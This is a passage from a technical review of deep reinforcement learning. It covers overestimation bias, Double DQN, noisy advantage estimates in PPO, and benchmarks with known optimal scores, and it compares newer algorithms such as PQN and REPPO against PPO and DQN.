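A large bias may also do no harm. Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) point out in *Relative Value Learning* that adding the same constant to every value leaves the choice of action unchanged. The harm comes from overestimating some actions more than others, which Döring and colleagues illustrate with a small example. The agent first goes left or right, then picks one of several actions with random rewards. In one version, the left side has ten actions, each with a mean reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 5, and the right side has five, each with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going right is correct, but after 100 tries of each action, the highest estimate averages 0.67 on the left and 0.22 on the right. It takes about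 1,070 tries of each action for these averages to become equal.

### Double Q-learning and Double DQN

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two estimates of the Q-function and trains them on different data. To update the first, it uses the first to pick the best next action and the second to say what that action is worth:

$$r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\big).$$

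In the example with ten worthless actions, $Q_1$ picks the action with the most positive error, but $Q_2$'s error for that action is independent and averages 0, so the bias disappears.

Double Q-learning can underestimate the maximum value when the actions differ in value. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and all errors are standard normal. The maximum in ordinary Q-learning averages 1.20, which is 0.20 too high. In double Q-learning, the worse action has the higher $Q_1$ estimate 24% of the time, and its $Q_2$ estimate is 0 on average. The double Q-learning estimate therefore averages 0.76, which is 0.24 too low.

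Double DQN applies part of this idea to DQN without training a second network. The main network picks the next action and the target network evaluates it. In the earlier Breakout example, DQN's target was 3.475 because the target network rated "stay" highest. If the main network rates "left" highest, and the target network values "left" at 2.1, Double DQN's target is $1 + 0.99 \times 2.1 = 3.079$.

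This small change to the target raised DQN's median Atari score in 2016, a state-of-the-art result at the time, and Rainbow later adopted it. The games in that test had no sticky actions, so the gain came mostly from correcting the network's own errors and doesn't show whether the change helps with random rewards.

### Training two Q-functions

The target network is a poor check on the main network because it is an old copy that often overestimates the same actions. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) therefore trained two Q-functions in *Deep Double Q-learning*. Their standard version is a single network with two sets of outputs. Each set learns from its own random batch of transitions and evaluates the actions that the other picks. The agent acts on the average of the two.

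Deep Double Q-learning was compared with Double DQN on 57 Atari games with sticky actions, using five seeds per game. Overestimation was measured by comparing the predicted values with the discounted returns the agents went on to earn. Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Deep Double Q-learning reduced the overestimation in 42 games, learned better in 47, and had an interquartile mean score 31% higher.

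Nagarajan and colleagues also tried sharing less of the network between the two Q-functions.

| What the two Q-functions share | Interquartile mean score, compared with Double DQN | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the output layer | 31% higher | Usually too high |
| Only the convolutional layers | 32% higher | Lower, often negative |
| Nothing | 23% higher | Lowest, often negative |

The version with the lowest estimates had the smallest gain. Giving each Q-function its own replay buffer brought the standard version's bias closer to zero but slightly lowered its scores on a set of 11 games. Separate buffers lowered scores substantially when the networks were fully separate. Bias therefore doesn't reliably predict how well an agent plays. Two separate networks make more independent errors, but neither can use what the other learns.

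The standard version's lower bias doesn't seem to come from making half as many updates as Double DQN, because the bias stayed below Double DQN's when Nagarajan and colleagues doubled the number of updates. Giving Double DQN fewer updates didn't improve its scores. The case for training two Q-functions is fairly strong, at least for games where the only randomness is an occasional late move.

### A grid with a noisy region and a false goal

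Döring and colleagues designed a task with much more randomness. The agent moves around a grid of 16 squares. The real goal gives a reward of 1 and is at least five moves from the start, while a false goal gives 0.65 and is three moves away. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the real goal is worth about 0.66 at the start and the false one about 0.53. Most squares give −0.05 or +0.05 with equal probability. In one region, the reward is −2.1 or +2 with equal probability, so the average reward for each step there is −0.05.

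A typical reward in the noisy region is about 15 times as large as the difference between the two goals. Even after the agent has tried four actions with such rewards 100 times each, the highest of the four estimates is about 0.21 too high on average. Plain Q-learning strongly overestimated the actions that lead into the region or stay inside it, so its agent spent much of its time there. Double Q-learning instead strongly underestimated the values of neighbouring actions, which the false goal and the noisy region make very uneven.

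ADDQ (adaptive distributional double Q-learning) mixes the two methods. It learns a probability distribution of returns for each action instead of a single average, which shows how uncertain the action's return is. It then compares the variance of an action's returns with the average variance over all actions in the same state.

| Variance relative to the state's average | Weight on Q-learning | Weight on double Q-learning |
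|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 to 1.25 | 50% | 50% |
| Above 1.25 | 25% | 75% |

On the grid, ADDQ's bias was much smaller than that of either parent method, and smaller than that of three methods that combine more Q-functions. Changing the thresholds made little difference.

This is good evidence that noisy rewards can mislead Q-learning, but weak evidence about DQN, because the agents on the grid stored their estimates in tables and Döring and colleagues built the grid to be hard for both older methods. They also tested ADDQ with neural networks on ten Atari games, with ten seeds each, and it scored higher than versions using only Q-learning or only double Q-learning. But they describe those games as essentially deterministic, so the uncertainty came mainly from the networks. On simulated robots, ADDQ did far worse than a simpler method that always uses the lower of two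 estimates. None of these experiments trained a deep network on rewards as noisy as the grid's.

### Luck in PPO's advantages

PPO's critic estimates the average return of the current policy and takes no maximum over actions, so it doesn't have this bias. However, PPO's advantage estimates are noisy. *Subjective functions* (2025) explains that an action's advantage is the expected value of the critic's one-step error. PPO has to estimate it from individual errors, and each error depends partly on chance.

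The slippery four-square corridor, where one move in five fails, shows the effect. Suppose the policy always goes right and the critic is perfect. The start is then worth 0.512. If the first move succeeds, the remaining value is 0.64, for an error of +0.128. If the agent slips, it can no longer reach square 4 in time, and the error is −0.512. The average is

$$0.8 \times 0.128 - 0.2 \times 0.512 = 0,$$

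which is the true advantage of going right under a policy that always does so. But no single attempt gives 0. After every slip, PPO's update pushes down the probability of the best action.

A higher $\lambda$ makes the estimate rely less on the critic but adds more noise from luck. In this corridor, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 increases the standard deviation of the first move's estimate from 0.26 to 0.50. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that high variance of this kind slows learning.

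Small differences between actions are expensive to detect. Suppose one action is better than another by 0.1 and the outcomes of both have a standard deviation of 1. With $n$ samples of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. For the gap to equal two standard errors,

$$0.1 = 2\sqrt{2/n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = 800.$$

With 100 samples of each action, the worse action looks better 24% of the time, and this falls to about 2% with 800 samples of each. If the gap between the actions' true averages were half as large, it would take four times as many samples to get the same error rates.

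A round of PPO on Atari probably contains few transitions from the same state, so PPO has little data for averaging out luck in any one state. It can still learn because its network generalizes across similar states and because good and bad luck tend to cancel over many small updates. The thousands of parallel simulators used in robotics also help average out luck. An early run of bad luck can still hurt learning for a long time if it makes a good action so unlikely that the agent rarely tries it again.

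### Separating luck from skill

In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) proposed learning the advantages directly. Their method fits an advantage to each action in each state, and requires the advantages in a state to average zero under the current policy. It chooses the advantages that, when subtracted from the rewards, make returns from the same starting state as similar as possible. In three groups of tasks with discrete actions, it outperformed generalised advantage estimation in most environments.

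In a random environment, however, returns differ even after the method has accounted for every action. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, dealt with this by treating chance as a second player, whose "actions" determine what happens after each move. A return then splits into three parts:

$$G = V^\pi(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t\left(A_t + B_t\right).$$

$V^\pi(s_0)$ is the average return from the start, $A_t$ is the advantage of the agent's action (skill), and $B_t$ is the difference between what happened and what was expected after that action (luck). In the slippery corridor, three successful moves under the policy that always goes right have skill terms of 0 and luck terms of 0.128, 0.16 and 0.2. Adding these to the starting value of 0.512 gives the return of 1.

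To estimate luck, the agent needs a model of what else could have happened, so it learns one that sorts outcomes into a small number of types. Estimating luck matters most when the agent learns from data collected by an older policy, because ignoring luck can then bias the estimates. In data from the current policy, luck only adds noise.

Pan and Schölkopf tested the idea on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, some deterministic and some random. They trained an agent with a replay buffer and changed only how its critic learned, using 20 seeds for each version. The versions with and without the luck term did about equally well in the deterministic games, but the version with it did clearly better in the random ones. The deterministic games make this a useful test because the correction should help only where luck affects the outcome. However, the agent wasn't PPO, and the two groups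 contained different games.

Pan and Schölkopf's newer version, in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds the method to an agent resembling DQN. They trained it for 20 million frames on each of 47 Atari games with sticky actions, using five seeds. A small version roughly matched the score Rainbow reached after 200 million frames. They also measured how much each part of a larger version contributed.

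| Version | Interquartile mean score |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 2.79 |
| Sees only the last four frames, with no longer memory | 2.33 |
| No luck term | 1.75 |
| Learns from one step at a time instead of 16 | 1.05 |

Removing the luck term lowers the score by more than a third, but only part of this drop is due to sticky actions. Most of the uncertainty in these games comes from what the screen doesn't show, such as an enemy tank outside the player's view. To the agent, an event with a hidden cause looks the same as a random one. Pan and Schölkopf left out games that are hard to explore, so the results don't show whether the method helps when rewards are rare.

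### Post-decision states on a slippery lake

In some problems, the programmer already knows which part of a step is random. If a factory has 5 units in stock and makes 10 more, it will have 15 before any customer arrives, and only customer demand is random. Operations researchers call the 15 units in stock the post-decision state.

In *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Environments with Stochastic Variables*, Felizardo, Brandimarte and colleagues (2025) built this split into PPO. Their algorithm, PDPPO, has one critic for ordinary states and another for post-decision states. It computes an advantage estimate with each and uses the larger one. They argue that this favours actions with the most potential for improvement. But taking the larger estimate also brings back the bias that double Q-learning removes. If two estimates have independent standard normal errors, the larger is 0.56 too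 high on average, and the bias is greatest for the actions with the noisiest outcomes.

Felizardo and colleagues first compared PDPPO with PPO on a modified version of Frozen Lake, a 10 × 10 grid of slippery ice. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for falling into a hole. The paper gives each square an 80% chance of being a hole, but that would almost never leave a route to the goal, so 80% is probably the chance that a square is safe. Over 30 runs, PDPPO's total reward averaged 1,334, compared with 829 for PPO. The difference is statistically significant, although PDPPO's results varied much more between runs (a standard deviation of 1,057, compared with 419 for PPO).

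Frozen Lake combines two difficulties, random movement and a rare reward, that need different remedies. Sampling each action more often averages out the luck, but it doesn't help an agent that never reaches the goal. Planned exploration can find the goal, but the agent still has to work out whether it succeeded through skill or luck. Random exploration fails in the 21-square corridor even though the environment has no randomness. It also fails in Montezuma's Revenge. That was the only game where Double DQN didn't overestimate values, probably because an agent that finds no rewards has little to overestimate.

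Felizardo and colleagues report results only for the lake with slippery ice. PPO's reward hardly rose during training, which could mean that it rarely found the goal or that it couldn't learn from noisy successes. PDPPO's lead therefore doesn't show that it handles randomness better. Testing the lake with and without slippery ice, and with the goal near and far, would separate the two explanations.

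### Lot-sizing with random demand

Their second problem is a better test, because costs arise in every period. A factory must decide which machines make which items while demand varies at random. It incurs costs for changing a machine's set-up, storing unsold items and missing sales. Felizardo and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times on three factory sizes. The table gives the total cost over training, in millions.

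| Factory | PPO | PDPPO with one critic | PDPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items, 10 machines | 1.95 | 2.10 | 1.51 |
| 25 items, 10 machines | 3.97 | 2.86 | 2.39 |
| 25 items, 15 machines | 3.65 | 3.00 | 2.20 |

PDPPO's total cost was 22% lower than PPO's in the smallest factory and 40% lower in the other two. Faster learning lowers these totals, so the best result in each run is a better measure of how good the policies became. The gap was smaller by that measure. PDPPO's best cost was 32% lower than PPO's in the second factory and 24% lower in the third, with no significant difference in the first. According to the abstract, PDPPO achieves nearly double PPO's maximum reward in some scenarios, but no average in the paper's tables shows a gap that large.

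The version with one critic, which used only post-decision states, did worse than PPO in the smallest factory, so the split alone isn't always enough. Felizardo and colleagues used the same settings for all the algorithms, taking them mostly from earlier work without extensive tuning, and a better-tuned PPO might have done better. They also didn't run the factories with fixed demand. If PDPPO led by as much there, its advantage would have more to do with the extra critic than with randomness. PDPPO also relies on a rule for computing the post-decision state, which PPO doesn't need and many environments can't provide.

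### Maintaining six bearings

*Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) compares DQN and PPO with a planning algorithm on a maintenance problem. Six machine bearings wear out at different rates, and a single crew can service one per step. The data come from real bearings, which failed after 515 to 2,803 steps. Each episode lasts 8,000 steps. A running bearing costs 1 per step, and a service costs 25. A bearing that fails incurs a penalty, stays broken and adds no further cost.

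The randomness enters when the crew services a bearing. In the repeatable version of the task, the bearing gets its original lifetime again. In the random version, its new lifetime comes from a probability distribution fitted to the six original lifetimes. The table shows the average cost per episode over three seeds, with the average number of failures in brackets.

| Penalty per failure | DQN, repeatable | DQN, random | PPO, repeatable | PPO, random |
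|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,134 (6.0) | 8,134 (6.0) | 15,918 (5.2) | 11,708 (6.0) |
| 500 | 10,534 (6.0) | 10,534 (6.0) | 32,973 (3.4) | 29,375 (4.1) |
| 1,000 | 13,534 (6.0) | 13,534 (6.0) | 25,330 (5.1) | 22,570 (5.3) |
| 5,000 | 37,534 (6.0) | 37,534 (6.0) | 47,427 (2.6) | 45,786 (4.4) |
| 10,000 | 66,856 (5.7) | 67,676 (5.2) | 54,780 (1.2) | 66,738 (3.8) |

The planner searches 20 steps ahead and assigns an infinite cost to any failure. It had no failures at any penalty, so it was always the most reliable of the three. Its cost was 49,176 in the repeatable version and 48,936 in the random one. DQN had the lowest cost at the four lower penalties, and the planner had the lowest cost at the highest penalty.

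At the four lower penalties, DQN kept its costs low by letting every bearing run until it broke. Its cost at each is exactly 7,534, the sum of the six original lifetimes in steps, plus six penalties. This policy makes sense under the cost model, although Lee and colleagues call it degenerate, because running a bearing costs money and the model assigns no value to the work the bearing does. At a penalty of 5,000, letting the longest-lived bearing fail costs 7,803, while keeping it running to the end costs more than 8,000. In the repeatable version, doing no maintenance is the cheapest policy at every penalty up to 5,000.

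DQN's identical results in the two versions also don't show how it copes with randomness. The first lifetimes are the same in both versions, and only a serviced bearing gets a random lifetime, so an agent that never calls the crew never encounters the randomness.

DQN's real failure is at a penalty of 10,000, where maintenance is clearly worthwhile. Lee and colleagues suspect discounting, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ a penalty 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its size. This can't be the whole explanation, because just before a failure the penalty has almost its full weight and a service still reduces the reward by only 25. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 also hardly helped. Another possible cause is exploration. If DQN takes 5% of its actions at random during training, each bearing gets a service by chance about every 140 steps, so the longer-lived bearings almost never fail. The final test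 has no random actions, and most of these bearings fail. DQN's problem would then be that the penalty is rare in training, which is a form of rare reward, rather than randomness.

PPO's results are better evidence that randomness matters. PPO had more failures with random lifetimes at all five penalties. At the highest penalty, failures rose from 1.2 to 3.8 and the cost rose by 22%. At the lower penalties its cost fell, because failures are cheaper than maintenance under this cost model. With three seeds, some of these differences could be chance.

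In Rawat's simulations, exact planning generally matched or beat learning wherever it could be computed. The maintenance study fits this pattern only at the highest penalty, and the planner took about 90 minutes per episode, compared with 10 seconds for a trained agent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the planner was perfectly reliable because it was forbidden to allow failures. A fairer comparison would give the planner and the agents the same objective, either by giving the planner a finite penalty for failures or by forbidding the agents to let a bearing fail.

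## Harder benchmarks with a known best score

Part of the reputation of PPO and DQN may come from easy tests. Many standard benchmark environments have a short effective horizon, meaning that a little lookahead and a few random trials are enough to identify the best next action. Algorithms that explore at random do well in these environments, but their scores there are poor predictors of how they will perform in harder ones. Two newer benchmarks are harder, and the best possible score is known for both.

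### The Effective Horizon Challenge

*The Effective Horizon Challenge* (Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) presents 43 environments with much longer effective horizons than those in earlier benchmarks. PPO found an optimal policy in 8 of them (19%) and DQN in 12 (28%). In earlier work, Laidlaw and colleagues tested both algorithms on sticky-action versions of BRIDGE, the set of 155 shortened environments that Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan had built. PPO solved 98 of them and DQN solved 78, so those success rates were at least 63% and 50%. DQN's four-environment lead on the new benchmark is too small to mean much.

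The 43 environments have small state spaces, short episodes, shaped rewards (extra rewards for partial progress) and no randomness. These properties make the result more informative, because a failure is harder to attribute to millions of states, a single distant reward or chance.

The results come from a workshop abstract, which leaves out the training budget, how the team chose the environments and the scores of any other algorithms. The choice of environments matters most. If the team selected them only for their long effective horizons, the failures support the theory that long effective horizons make deep reinforcement learning fail. If it also favoured environments that PPO had already failed to solve, that selection would partly explain the low success rate. The budget also matters, because an agent that has not solved an environment when training stops might still solve it with more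 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues stopped at five million steps in the sticky-action tests.

### A tunnel that looks bad under random play

A small made-up environment shows how a problem can have all these easy features and still be hard. The agent first chooses the left or right tunnel and gets no reward for the choice. Each tunnel has five squares, with two possible actions on each. In the left tunnel, every action gives a reward of 0.1 and moves the agent forward. In the right tunnel, only one of the two actions is correct. Correct actions give a reward of 0.1 on the first four squares and 1 on the fifth, while a wrong action drops the agent into a pit, where it gets no more reward.

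The left tunnel always pays 0.5 in total, and the right tunnel pays up to 1.4. Going right is therefore the best first action. To find its value under random play, let $R_j$ be the expected return with $j$ squares of the right tunnel still to cross. Each action has an even chance of being correct, so

$$R_1 = \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5, \qquad R_j = \tfrac12\,(0.1 + R_{j-1}),$$

which gives $R_5 = 0.125$. Random play makes the right tunnel look four times worse than the left one. Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), a simple algorithm from Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, picks the action with the best average return under random play, so it goes left if it looks only one action ahead. More trials just make it surer of the wrong answer.

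Looking further ahead helps, because the search can then fix several correct actions before random play takes over.

| Correct actions fixed after going right | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.4 |

The right tunnel beats the left one's 0.5 only when the search fixes three correct actions after the first choice, so it has to look four actions ahead and compare 16 sequences. If each tunnel has 20 squares and the rewards stay the same, the environment has only 42 states and 21 steps per episode, but the search has to look 19 actions ahead and compare 524,288 sequences.

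PPO has a similar problem, although it doesn't search like this. Its untrained policy is close to random, so its first updates make going right less likely. Meanwhile, it learns the correct actions from the episodes in which it still goes right. In the short version, going right becomes the better choice once PPO picks the correct action about 78% of the time on every square. In the long version, it must pick correctly over 97% of the time, and by then it may have almost stopped going right.

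DQN's update target uses the value of the best next action instead of an average over the possible next actions, so likely mistakes further along don't lower its estimate for going right. But it still has to reach the last square to learn about the final reward.

### Building a problem from its solution

Laidlaw and colleagues' environments are small enough for a computer to find the optimum, which is usually impossible for a robot with continuous positions and torques. In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing the optimal value function first and then deriving an environment in which it is correct.

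A one-dimensional example shows how this works. The state $s$ is the distance from a target, the action $a$ pushes the state up or down, and each step costs $0.74s^2 + a^2$. The agent tries to minimise the total cost, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The next state is $f(s) + a$, where $f$, the drift, is where the system would go without any action. Normally the designer would specify $f$ and then look for the lowest possible cost. Here the designer decides that the lowest cost from any state will be $V^*(s) = 2s^2$, and the Bellman equation determines $f$:

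$$2s^2 = 0.74s^2 + \min_a\left[a^2 + 0.9 \times 2\,(f(s)+a)^2\right].$$

Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives $a = -\tfrac{9}{14}f(s)$, and the minimum is then $\tfrac{9}{14}f(s)^2$. The equation becomes $1.26s^2 = \tfrac{9}{14}f(s)^2$, so $f(s) = 1.4s$ is a solution. The best action is $-0.9s$, which halves the distance to the target at every step.

At $s = 10$, the best action is −9, so the first step has a cost of $74 + 81 = 155$. The next state is 5, which has a discounted future cost of $0.9 \times 50 = 45$. The total is 200, which matches the planned value of $2 \times 10^2$.

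Random disturbances don't change the best action here, as long as they average zero and are independent from step to step. If their variance is 1, they add a constant 18 to the lowest cost.

In several dimensions, the same equation fixes the length of the drift, measured in a suitable way, but not its direction. The designer can therefore rotate the drift by an angle that depends on the state, which makes the system nonlinear without changing the optimum. The agent trains without seeing the solution, which the researchers use only to judge the result.

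### PPO's distance from the optimum

The main measure is the optimality gap,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{cost of the learned policy} - \text{lowest possible cost}}{\text{lowest possible cost}}.$$

A gap of 0 is perfect, and a gap of 1 means that the policy costs twice as much as necessary. Ouerdane and colleagues report results for PPO and four other algorithms on five kinds of problem:

- a jointed arm that starts each episode in a different position;
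- the same kind of arm with a fixed starting position;
- a vehicle that responds to commands with a delay;
- a simplified quadrotor with gusts of wind, whose motors exaggerate large commands;
- a two-dimensional system in which the best action jumps abruptly when the state crosses a line.

*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (Ibrahim, Ouerdane et al., March 2026) first reported the arm and vehicle results. DQN can't be used on these tasks because all the actions are continuous. TD3 in the table is a refinement of DDPG.

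| Problem | PPO's gap | 95% interval | Best other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, varied starts | 332 | 49 to 845 | TD3, 59 |
| Arm, fixed start | 65 | 37 to 96 | DDPG, 648 |
| Vehicle | 15.8 | 4.6 to 30.7 | A2C, 5,600 |
| Quadrotor | 0.59 | 0.47 to 0.74 | SAC, 0.61 |
| Abrupt switch | 5.1 | 2.1 to 8.2 | SAC, 1.05 |

On the vehicle, PPO's gap of 15.8 means that its policy has almost 17 times the cost of the best one, although Ouerdane and colleagues describe PPO as near the certified optimum there. An ordinary benchmark, with no known best score, would make this result look like a clear success, because PPO's gap is about 350 times smaller than the runner-up's. PPO comes reasonably close to the optimum only on the quadrotor.

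The comparison on the vehicle was also uneven. Ibrahim and colleagues state that all the algorithms had the same number of training steps, but later acknowledge that PPO and A2C had far more on the vehicle. The extra training can't fully explain PPO's lead, because A2C had the same advantage and did badly.

In an unstable system, a policy that is slightly too weak can produce an enormous gap, which helps explain the huge gaps here. In the one-dimensional example, the state grows by 40% per step if the agent does nothing. Starting from 10, ten steps without any action add up to a cost of about 28,000, or 140 times the lowest possible cost of the whole task.

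Dividing by the optimum can also distort comparisons between problems, much as a weak human tester inflated DQN's score in Video Pinball. PPO's gap on the arm is five times larger with varied starts than with a fixed one, but its regret, which the researchers describe as accumulated excess cost, is smaller (about 1,500 versus 4,100). One likely reason is that some of the varied starts are close to the target, where the lowest possible cost is small.

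The abrupt-switch result needs the most caution. Each agent trained for only 30,000 steps, about 3% of the number used in the 2017 robot tests, so the gap mostly reflects how quickly PPO learns. One of the five versions of this problem also fails the paper's own test for a certified optimum. Ouerdane and colleagues say they excluded it, but the caption of their results table includes it.

### The failures behind the averages

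PPO's interval on the arm with varied starts runs from 49 to 845, which suggests that a few terrible results dominate the mean. Most of the policies could be far better than the mean.

On the same problem, A2C and DDPG have almost equal mean gaps (2,360 and 2,290), but A2C's results cluster around its mean, while DDPG's vary widely and include extreme failures. Ouerdane and colleagues plot every available result and find such extremes for several algorithms, with some gaps orders of magnitude larger than others. On the vehicle, PPO's results are close together, while the other four algorithms have long tails of failures.

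A known optimum also lets researchers measure consistency across many problems. In an earlier experiment that Ouerdane and colleagues describe, PPO trained on 160 generated systems, half with the optimiser Adam and half with its variant RAdam. The variance of the results differed by a factor of 2.59 between the two groups ($p \approx 0.00002$). This p-value comes from an F-test, which assumes roughly bell-shaped data, so a few extreme failures could make it far too low.

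### Causes and distances

The Effective Horizon Challenge tests a predicted cause of failure. If PPO and DQN had solved most of its environments, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. But its published results count only optimal policies as successes, so they don't distinguish an agent that earns 99% of the best return from one that earns nothing. In the tunnel, an agent that always goes left earns 36% of the best return but would also count as a failure.

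The converse-optimality benchmark measures how far an agent's score is from the best possible score, but not why. PPO's gap on the arm could come from a poor critic, too little training or badly chosen settings. Exploration seems a less likely cause than in the tunnel, because the agent receives a cost at every step that reflects how far it is from the target.

The benchmark's adjustable settings can still narrow down the causes. Ibrahim and colleagues varied how strongly the arm responds to its motors. A stronger response lowers the best possible cost, but the trained agents fell further behind it. The researchers suggest that a stronger response also magnifies every mistake. They needed to know the best possible cost to separate the difficulty of the problem from the difficulty of learning to solve it.

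An experiment could combine the two approaches by varying only the effective horizon of an environment and reporting how far each agent ended up from the optimum. The tunnel would be a simple place to start, since changing its length changes the lookahead required. Its length also changes the number of steps, so a fair test would need to add harmless steps to the shorter versions.

### How realistic are the problems?

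Nobody needs deep reinforcement learning for a deterministic environment with a small state space, because a planner with a table of the states can solve one like the 42-state tunnel almost instantly. The challenge matters for practical work only if larger problems are hard for the same reason.

Li, Vaezipoor and colleagues argue in *Exploring Long-Horizon Reasoning with Deep RL in Combinatorially Hard Tasks* that many real tasks combine fine motor control with difficult choices about what to do and in what order, and that standard benchmarks mostly lack such choices. They built MuJoCo tasks around problems like the travelling salesman, in which an agent must find the shortest route through a set of places. Leading reinforcement learning methods did poorly on these tasks.

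The drift in the arm and vehicle problems comes from an equation that guarantees a known answer, not from the physics of a real machine, although both look more like engineering problems. Their costs are also quadratic, and their disturbances are independent from step to step. A real arm may have friction, hard joint limits and persistent errors. Ouerdane and colleagues accept that success on their problems doesn't show that an algorithm is ready for use.

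Standard benchmarks are not clearly more representative. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compared versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from different benchmark suites. The choice of suite drastically changed how well algorithms appeared to perform, and the versions did not seem representative of each other.

Engineers can also change a problem that is too hard for their algorithm, which a fixed benchmark doesn't allow. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* found that training became more stable when one action could bundle several steps, or when the task had intermediate goals. The agents also did better at Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. In the tunnel, a single action for "cross all the squares correctly" would let even one-step lookahead find the best route, but someone would first have to know that the action was worth adding.

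## Newer algorithms measured against PPO and DQN

Four recent algorithms each began with a theoretical argument about a weakness in PPO, DQN or both, and their developers tested them against these baselines. A higher score supports the argument only if the change based on it caused the gain.

### PQN: Q-learning without a replay buffer or target network

DQN needs its replay buffer and target network for stability, but a large buffer can leave little room for simulators in a graphics card's memory. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) argued that a normalised network can be stable without a replay buffer or target network. They called their algorithm PQN, for parallelised Q-network.

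The runaway example from the DQN section illustrates this. Let the values of states A and B be $aw$ and $bw$, where $w$ is the only parameter and all rewards are 0. An update on the step from A to B changes $w$ in proportion to $a(\gamma b - a)w$, so an error in $w$ grows whenever $a(\gamma b - a)$ is positive. With $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is 0.98, so the error grows.

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) rescales a layer's output vector to a length of at most 1. If neither $a$ nor $b$ can exceed 1, then $a(\gamma b - a)$ can't exceed $\gamma^2/4$, or about 0.245, whatever policy collected the data. The example comes very close to this limit when $a$ shrinks to 0.5 and $b$ to 1. Subtracting a penalty of $0.25w$ from the update then makes the total slightly negative, so the error shrinks.

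Gallici and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. The network's curvature is a second source of instability, but its effect shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ as the number of units $k$ grows. Every sufficiently wide network with LayerNorm and the penalty is therefore stable. However, the proof assumes a fixed source of data, whereas PQN's policy changes as it learns. A stable network can also still settle on wrong values.

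PQN collects data much as PPO does. On Atari, it runs 128 copies of the game for 32 steps each, makes 64 updates with the 4,096 transitions and discards them. It explores by $\epsilon$-greedy and computes its targets backwards from the end of each batch:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\left[\lambda R_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\right].$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the target uses only the next reward, as in DQN. PQN uses $\lambda = 0.65$ on Atari, so its targets also include later rewards. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), which proposes a new network design for Atari agents, describes PQN's targets as more stable than DQN's.

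The main comparison used Atari-10, ten games whose scores predict the median score over the full set of Atari games. The scores below are percentages of the human tester's score, and PQN's come from three random seeds.

| Algorithm | Frames per game | Hours per game | Atari-10 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 200 million | 2.5 | 165 |
| PQN | 200 million | 1 | 191 |
| PQN | 400 million | 2 | 243 |
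| Rainbow | 200 million | 100 | 239 |

The PPO baseline is CleanRL's implementation, one of the three that did well in the comparison of five codebases. PQN used the same environment and network settings. The Rainbow scores come from the original Rainbow paper. When Gallici and colleagues switched to Dopamine's rules, which include sticky actions, PQN still outperformed Rainbow but needed 800 million frames.

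PQN's speed is its clearest advantage over DQN. It reached a score of 20 in Pong in under four minutes, while CleanRL's DQN took almost six hours. PQN explores no better than DQN, and it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge.

### REPPO: following the slope of the Q-function

PPO uses a score-based policy gradient, which needs many samples because each one contains little information about which nearby action would have been better. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) presents REPPO, an algorithm that instead uses a pathwise gradient, which follows the slope of a learned Q-function.

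Suppose a robot has one motor, and the policy draws its torque $a$ from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the Q-value is $-(a-2)^2$, the best torque is 2. The score-based estimate of how to change the mean is the advantage times $a$, while the pathwise estimate is the slope of the Q-value, $-2(a-2)$.

| Torque tried | Advantage | Score-based estimate | Pathwise estimate |
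|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Over many samples, both estimates average 4, the correct gradient. But the score-based estimate has a standard deviation of 6.5, compared with 2 for the pathwise one, so it needs about ten times as many samples for the same precision.

The pathwise gradient is only as accurate as the Q-function used to compute it. PPO's critic can't provide this gradient because it estimates the value of a state, not of each action. SAC and TD3 learn a Q-function for this purpose, but they rely on a replay buffer to make it accurate. REPPO learns one from fresh data alone, using 131,072 transitions from 1,024 simulators in each round.

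REPPO limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies. If the new policy has moved too far from the old one in some state, the update there stops raising the Q-value and pulls the policy back. The critic predicts a probability for each of 151 value ranges instead of a single value, and its network uses LayerNorm. REPPO doesn't need PPO's probability ratio, because it can draw new actions from the current policy and use the critic to estimate their Q-values.

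Voelcker and colleagues tested REPPO on 23 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and eight ManiSkill tasks, in which robots handle objects. They trained it for 50 million steps with 20 seeds per task. For the control tasks, they compared it with published PPO scores and with PPO retuned for the 50-million-step budget. For ManiSkill, they used the PPO baseline that the benchmark's creators provide. In a timed comparison, REPPO and PPO both levelled off after 600 to 800 seconds on most tasks, and REPPO's normalised return was about 33% higher.

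On Atari-10, a version of REPPO for discrete actions roughly matched PQN. Both had an interquartile mean of 1.64.

### Reaching a high score and keeping it

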